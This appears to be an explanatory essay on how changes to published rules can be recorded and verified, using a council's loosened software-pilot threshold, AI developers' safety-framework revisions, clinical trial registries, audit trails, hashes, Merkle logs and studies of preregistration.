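A developer's list of changes is useful only if somebody outside the company can check it, and the same is true of the council's record of its pilot. Suppose a claimant looks up the pilot a year after it began. The council's website lists a stopping rule of 8% and an audit result of 6.5%, so the software seems to have passed. The page doesn't show that the rule used to be 5%, or that the council raised it after the software had failed.

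### What a record has to contain

The claimant needs seven pieces of information to tell open revision from silent drift. For each one, the table gives a change that could go unnoticed without it.

| Information | What could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| The earlier text | The council replaces 5% with 8%, and later readers assume that it was always 8%. |
| The exact change and its direction | The council announces that it has "refined" how it counts errors. Readers can't tell that small errors no longer count, or that this helps the software pass. |
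| The date | A threshold that the council chose in September, after the audit, passes for one it chose in January. |
| The reason | The council exempts one district while new staff learn the job. The exemption stays in place for years because nobody remembers what it was for. |
| Who approved the change | The pilot's manager starts making changes that only the full council may make. |
| What results they had seen | The manager reads a draft of the audit and gets the rule loosened the day before the result comes out. |
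| Any waivers | The rule still requires the council to end the pilot, but the council lets the software run for another month, six times in a row. |

The date of a revision doesn't show whether the person making it knew the results. The investigators in the CAPRICORN heart trial changed their endpoint late, but without knowing how the treatment groups compared. The manager who read the draft audit acted before the official result but already knew what it would be. A record that gave only dates would make the manager look better than the investigators.

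The record also has to cover how the 5% is measured. Somebody has to log a change to the auditors' instructions in the same way as a change to the 5% itself, even though the published rule stays the same. If there were no waivers, somebody should note that in the entry, because a blank could also mean that nobody kept track of them.

### A complete entry

Suppose the auditors from another authority, who knew only how often the clerks made mistakes, recommended an 8% threshold and the council adopted it. An honest entry might look like this.

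| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Stopping rule for the housing-benefit pilot. This is the first change to it. |
| Part changed | The threshold. All other parts stay the same. |
| Earlier text | "If more than 5% of the decisions are wrong, the council will end the pilot." |
| New text | "If more than 8% of the decisions are wrong, the council will end the pilot." |
| Direction | Looser |
| Effect on the latest result | The auditors found 26 errors in 400 claims (6.5%). The earlier text required the council to end the pilot. The new text lets it continue. |
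| Dates | The head of audit declared the result on 21 July 2025. An official proposed the change on 24 July. The council approved it on 16 September and published it the next day, when it took effect. |
| Reason | The council chose 5% in the belief that its clerks got about 3% of claims wrong. Old files show that they got 9% wrong. |
| What prompted the change | An official searched the files because the software had failed. Nobody had checked the clerks' error rate before. |
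| Who approved it | The full council, by 27 votes to 19 |
| Results they had seen | The councillors and the official knew the software's error rate. The outside auditors who recommended 8% have stated in writing that they did not. |
| Waivers | One. The leader of the council let the pilot run from 21 July to 16 September, although the rule required the council to end it. The rule makes no provision for waivers. |
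| Documents kept | Both versions of the rule, the auditors' instructions, their worksheets for all 400 claims, and the clerks' files |

The entry records three facts that critics can use. The council loosened its rule after a failure, the change reversed the outcome, and the leader let the pilot run for eight weeks without authority. Readers may still think the council was right to continue, and they can argue about that from the entry without first having to find out what happened.

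An AI developer that changes dozens of commitments at once could state once, for the whole revision, the dates, the approvers and the results the approvers had seen, because these are usually the same for all the changes.

### How far existing records go

A changelog contains only what the document's owner chose to include. In April 2026 Anthropic promised to log every further change to its Responsible Scaling Policy, on its website and in the policy. The website entry containing that promise explains two clarifications in version 3.1 and describes the rest as smaller edits "for style and clarity". But Zhu found that one of these edits affected which internal models a Risk Report has to cover, and neither the website nor the changelog mentioned it.

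Medical regulators write similar changelogs. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the international standard for running trials, has a history table that lists 26 places changed in 2016 without describing the changes. For the complete rewrite that followed, the table gives only the approval dates.

Anthropic's redline of version 3.1 marks the Risk Report edit but doesn't show the direction of the change. Readers also have to trust that the company started from the version it had published.

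Trial registries keep the old versions of each entry, so outsiders don't have to rely on the investigators for them. But *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) explains that ClinicalTrials.gov doesn't require a complete analysis plan, so investigators can change how they analyse an outcome without updating the entry. The entry's history also doesn't show what results the investigators had seen when they revised it.

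Psychologists often preregister their studies on the Open Science Framework, a website run by the Center for Open Science that saves a dated, read-only copy of each plan. Researchers can update the plan later if they explain why, and the original stays readable. The main weakness of this system is that researchers can register several plans privately and publish only the one that suits their results.

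Electronic audit trails record changes to the data, not the plan. The US rule 21 CFR Part 11 requires companies that keep electronic records for the FDA to use systems that automatically log the date and time whenever someone creates, changes or deletes a record. According to the eCFR's *Controls for closed systems*, changes must not "obscure previously recorded information", and companies must keep the trail at least as long as the records themselves. The audit trail clause doesn't call for a reason for the change. The ICH guideline does, where applicable, and it also warns against switching the trail off. Companies may edit the trail only in rare cases, such as to remove a patient's personal details entered by mistake, and they must log the edit.

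Gabriel Buta, writing for the pharmaceutical engineering society ISPE, complains that many companies treat the Part 11 clause as a formality. But a working audit trail can reveal changes to individual results, which a comparison of published rules cannot. If the council's auditors had marked 26 claims as wrong and then changed eight of them to correct, the trail would show eight changes, each with a name and a time. If the manager had instead told them before they started to ignore small errors, they would have marked those claims as correct the first time, and the trail would show no changes.

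The table shows which of the seven items each kind of record usually contains.

| Record | Earlier text | Exact change | Direction | Date | Reason | Who approved it | Results seen | Waivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changelog | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes | Sometimes | Rarely | No | No |
| Redline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Trial registry history | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
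| Preregistration with logged updates | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| ICH audit trail | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Usually | Only who made it | No | No |

A separate ICH rule covers what results had been seen before a revision. A company that departs from its planned analysis after learning which patients got which treatment must justify the departure and describe it in the trial report. No row includes waivers, because organisations that record them at all tend to do so elsewhere, as NASA did with the shuttle.

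The public can read the first three kinds of record, and preregistrations once their authors release them. Audit trails are normally open only to the company and to inspectors.

### Files that changed under the same name

Changelogs and redlines work only if a version number always refers to the same text. Zhu found nine cases in which an AI developer had replaced a framework with a different file under the same version label. Eight of the replacements were harmless. Microsoft repaired broken characters, for example, and OpenAI fixed some punctuation. Google DeepMind corrected a link and added a dated page to record the correction.

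The ninth was Meta's. The company had published version 1.1 of its framework in February 2025. By 28 March the file had changed but was still labelled version 1.1. The framework had covered models that match or exceed the abilities of the best existing ones, but Meta had deleted the words "match or", so it now covered only models that exceed them. Meta had also replaced "catastrophic outcome" with "threat scenario" in the condition for withholding a model. Zhu counts both changes as material.

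Two people could therefore have quoted version 1.1 accurately and still disagreed about what it required. When Meta published version 2 a year later, its changelog compared it with "version 1.1", and a reader would have had to know that two different texts had that label.

Companies can also take down old versions, as Anthropic did with the first three versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework. The changelog entry for 2 March 2026, six days after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, records that the company revised its risk tiers in all four risk categories. An outsider who didn't save a copy of the earlier version can't tell whether the tiers became stricter or looser.

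If a company is reasonably worried that people may follow a superseded document, it can mark the file as superseded and leave it online instead of withdrawing it.

### Copies kept by outsiders

Zhu could identify Meta's changes because the Internet Archive, a nonprofit library that saves dated copies of web pages, had both files. Fourteen of the documents in Zhu's collection came from the archive. Anyone can ask it to save a public page, so a critic who expects a rule to change can save the current version beforehand.

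The archive saves a page when its software visits or when someone asks, so two copies may be weeks apart and show only that the text changed sometime between them. It generally can't reach documents behind a login, and website owners can ask it to leave their pages out.

The Midas Project, a nonprofit, runs the AI Policy Watchtower, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones. According to Zhu, the Watchtower records individual changes but doesn't measure how common unannounced changes are.

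Open Terms Archive, which tracks the terms of online services, checks its documents twice a day, so it can usually date a change to within about twelve hours. Its *GenAI EU* collection has covered 56 documents from 12 AI services since November 2025. These documents set out how companies regulate the use of their products, so they may not include safety frameworks. The older *Generative AI Contrib* collection was larger, covering 141 documents from 48 services. A law school clinic at Sciences Po started it in 2023 for a research project, volunteers later took it over, and tracking ended in December 2025. When volunteers stop maintaining a collection, later changes to the rules may go unnoticed.

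### Hashes, timestamps and logs

If an outsider's saved copy differs from the text on a company's website, the company can claim that the copy is a forgery. Cryptographic methods can settle whether the copy is genuine.

A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, the function Zhu used, always produces 64 characters. The hash of the sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins d7a8fbb3, but if the sentence ends with a full stop, its hash begins ef537f25. Anyone who has a file can calculate its hash, but there is no known practical way to make a different file with the same hash. The two Meta files labelled version 1.1 have hashes beginning 9fa301d and 8f88ef3, so anyone who saved a copy in 2025 can check which one they have.

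A hash doesn't show when the file existed. For that, the council can use a timestamping service:

1. The council calculates the hash of its stopping rule and sends the hash to the service, which never sees the rule.
2. The service adds the current time and signs the hash and the time together with a secret key.
3. The council publishes the rule along with the signed timestamp.
4. A reader calculates the hash of the published rule and checks that it matches the one in the timestamp. The reader then uses the service's public key to check the signature.

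If everything matches, the rule existed in exactly this form by the stated time. The reader still has to trust the service not to backdate anything and to keep its key safe.

A Merkle log, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, requires less trust. Its operator combines the hashes of all the entries into a single hash, called the root, and publishes it. Suppose there are four entries, A to D, and H means "take the hash of". Then

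left = H(H(A), H(B))

right = H(H(C), H(D))

root of four = H(left, right)

If anyone alters entry B, its hash changes, which changes "left" and then the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator gives the reader H(D) and "left". The reader hashes C, combines the result with H(D) to get "right", combines that with "left", and checks that the result matches the published root. For a log of a million entries, the operator needs to supply only about 20 hashes.

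When the operator adds entries E and F, the new root is

root of six = H(root of four, H(H(E), H(F)))

A reader who wrote down the old root needs only the last pair's combined hash to check that the new root contains the old one. If the operator had rewritten B in the meantime, the check would fail. The operator can therefore add entries but can't change or delete one without being found out. Web browsers already rely on such logs to catch people who issue fraudulent security certificates for websites.

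The log protects only the entries that were in it when somebody else saved the root. A dishonest operator could also show one root to the council and another to the claimants, so readers have to compare the roots they received. The council could deal with both problems by printing the root in the local newspaper every month.

### Fixing a threshold without revealing it

Sometimes an organisation has a good reason to keep a threshold secret. The council may worry that its supplier would fix only enough errors to get just under 5%. Trial sponsors keep some interim rules in a confidential appendix because the formula could reveal the results. A hash lets an organisation commit to a rule without publishing it.

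The council adds a long random number to the text "5%" before hashing it. Otherwise, the supplier could hash every percentage from 0 to 100 in steps of a tenth, 1,001 in all, and find the match in a fraction of a second. After the audit, the council publishes both the text and the random number, and anyone can check that they produce the hash it published in January.

The council could cheat by publishing two hashes, one for a 5% rule and one for an 8% rule, and revealing only the rule that would keep the pilot running. To prevent this, it should enter a single hash in a public log and state that there is no other. It should also commit to a date for revealing the rule, since otherwise it could withhold it if the result was inconvenient.

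Redacted reports could use the same method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the company's pace of research. If Anthropic published a hash of the full text, the evidence would stay secret, but a regulator or court that later obtained the text could confirm that nobody had changed it since. If the company hashed each paragraph separately and combined the hashes in a Merkle tree, readers could also check that the visible paragraphs came from the original document.

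None of these methods proves that anyone followed the rule. The rule's hash stays the same even if the auditors break the rule by ignoring errors under £5. A timestamp shows that a text existed by a certain time, but its author may already have seen the results. A log preserves false entries too, so if the outside auditors knew the software's error rate but wrote that they didn't, the log will contain that false statement.

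The council can narrow the gap by also committing to the measure. Before the auditors start, it could timestamp their instructions and the list of 400 claims they will check. The auditors could not then draw a more convenient sample or change the definition of an error without leaving evidence. Someone would still have to recheck some of the claims to find out whether the auditors had followed their instructions.

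### Do records change what people do?

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, looked at 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered their outcomes in advance.

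One explanation is that the earlier investigators could measure many things and then present the most successful one as the primary outcome. The articles for seven of the 30 earlier trials never specified a primary outcome. Of the 25 later trials, 12 found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so investigators in about half might have reported a success if they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results.

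But other things changed around 2000 besides registration. Ordinary care for heart patients kept improving, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an added benefit. The institute also became directly involved in running most of the trials. Because every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, the comparison can't separate the effect of registration from the effects of these other changes, and Kaplan and Irvin make no causal claim.

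They do rule out some other explanations. For example, the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so the later trials weren't comparing new drugs with stronger treatments. Their list of trials also lets readers check whether the outcomes had become harder to improve. Sixteen of the earlier trials used intermediate measures such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, compared with four of the later ones. But among trials that counted deaths or events such as strokes, the share showing a benefit fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

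Later studies avoid the problem of timing by comparing registered and unregistered trials from the same years, and their results are mixed. *Association Between Trial Registration and Positive Study Findings* (Odutayo, Emdin and colleagues, 2017) found little evidence of a difference in how often the two groups reported positive findings. *Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors’ (ICMJE) prospective registration* found that 89% of unregistered trials in journals run by medical specialty societies reported favourable results, compared with 64% of registered ones. However, only 35 of those trials were unregistered, and teams that ignore registration may be careless in other ways too. *Trial registration as a safeguard against outcome reporting bias and spin* found significant results in 53% of registered acupuncture trials and 56% of the rest.

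Decker and Ottaviani looked for a more specific sign of manipulation, an excess of results with p-values just below 0.05. This excess appears when researchers adjust their analyses until the p-value drops below 0.05, or leave out results that don't. Among 1,206 drug trials registered after they had started, results were about 54% more common just below 0.05 than just above it. Among 3,604 trials registered in advance, there was no significant jump. The difference between the two groups remained after they adjusted for each trial's sponsor. Decker and Ottaviani caution that this doesn't prove cause and effect. Only about one eligible trial in ten had reported an exact p-value that they could use.

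Advance registration may also overcome bias from sponsors, as Oostrom (2024) suggests in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*. Across trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against each other, a drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had paid for the trial.

The evidence outside medicine is just as uneven. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered psychology studies had larger samples than similar studies that weren't preregistered, but reported positive results just as often. In research linking brain measures to psychological traits, *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found significant effects in 81% of preregistered studies and 97% of the others, though only 26 of the 515 studies were preregistered.

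The amount of detail in the record may be part of the explanation. Decker and Ottaviani cite a study of economics experiments in which registration alone made no difference to the signs of manipulation, but studies with a complete analysis plan showed fewer of them. A registry entry that names an outcome but leaves the analysis open still gives researchers many ways to analyze the data.

Enforcement may matter too. US law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day for trial sponsors who fail to report results to ClinicalTrials.gov. Fewer than half of the trials that Decker and Ottaviani considered had reported results there. The FDA issued its first notice of non-compliance in April 2021, and two years later it had issued four and collected no fines.
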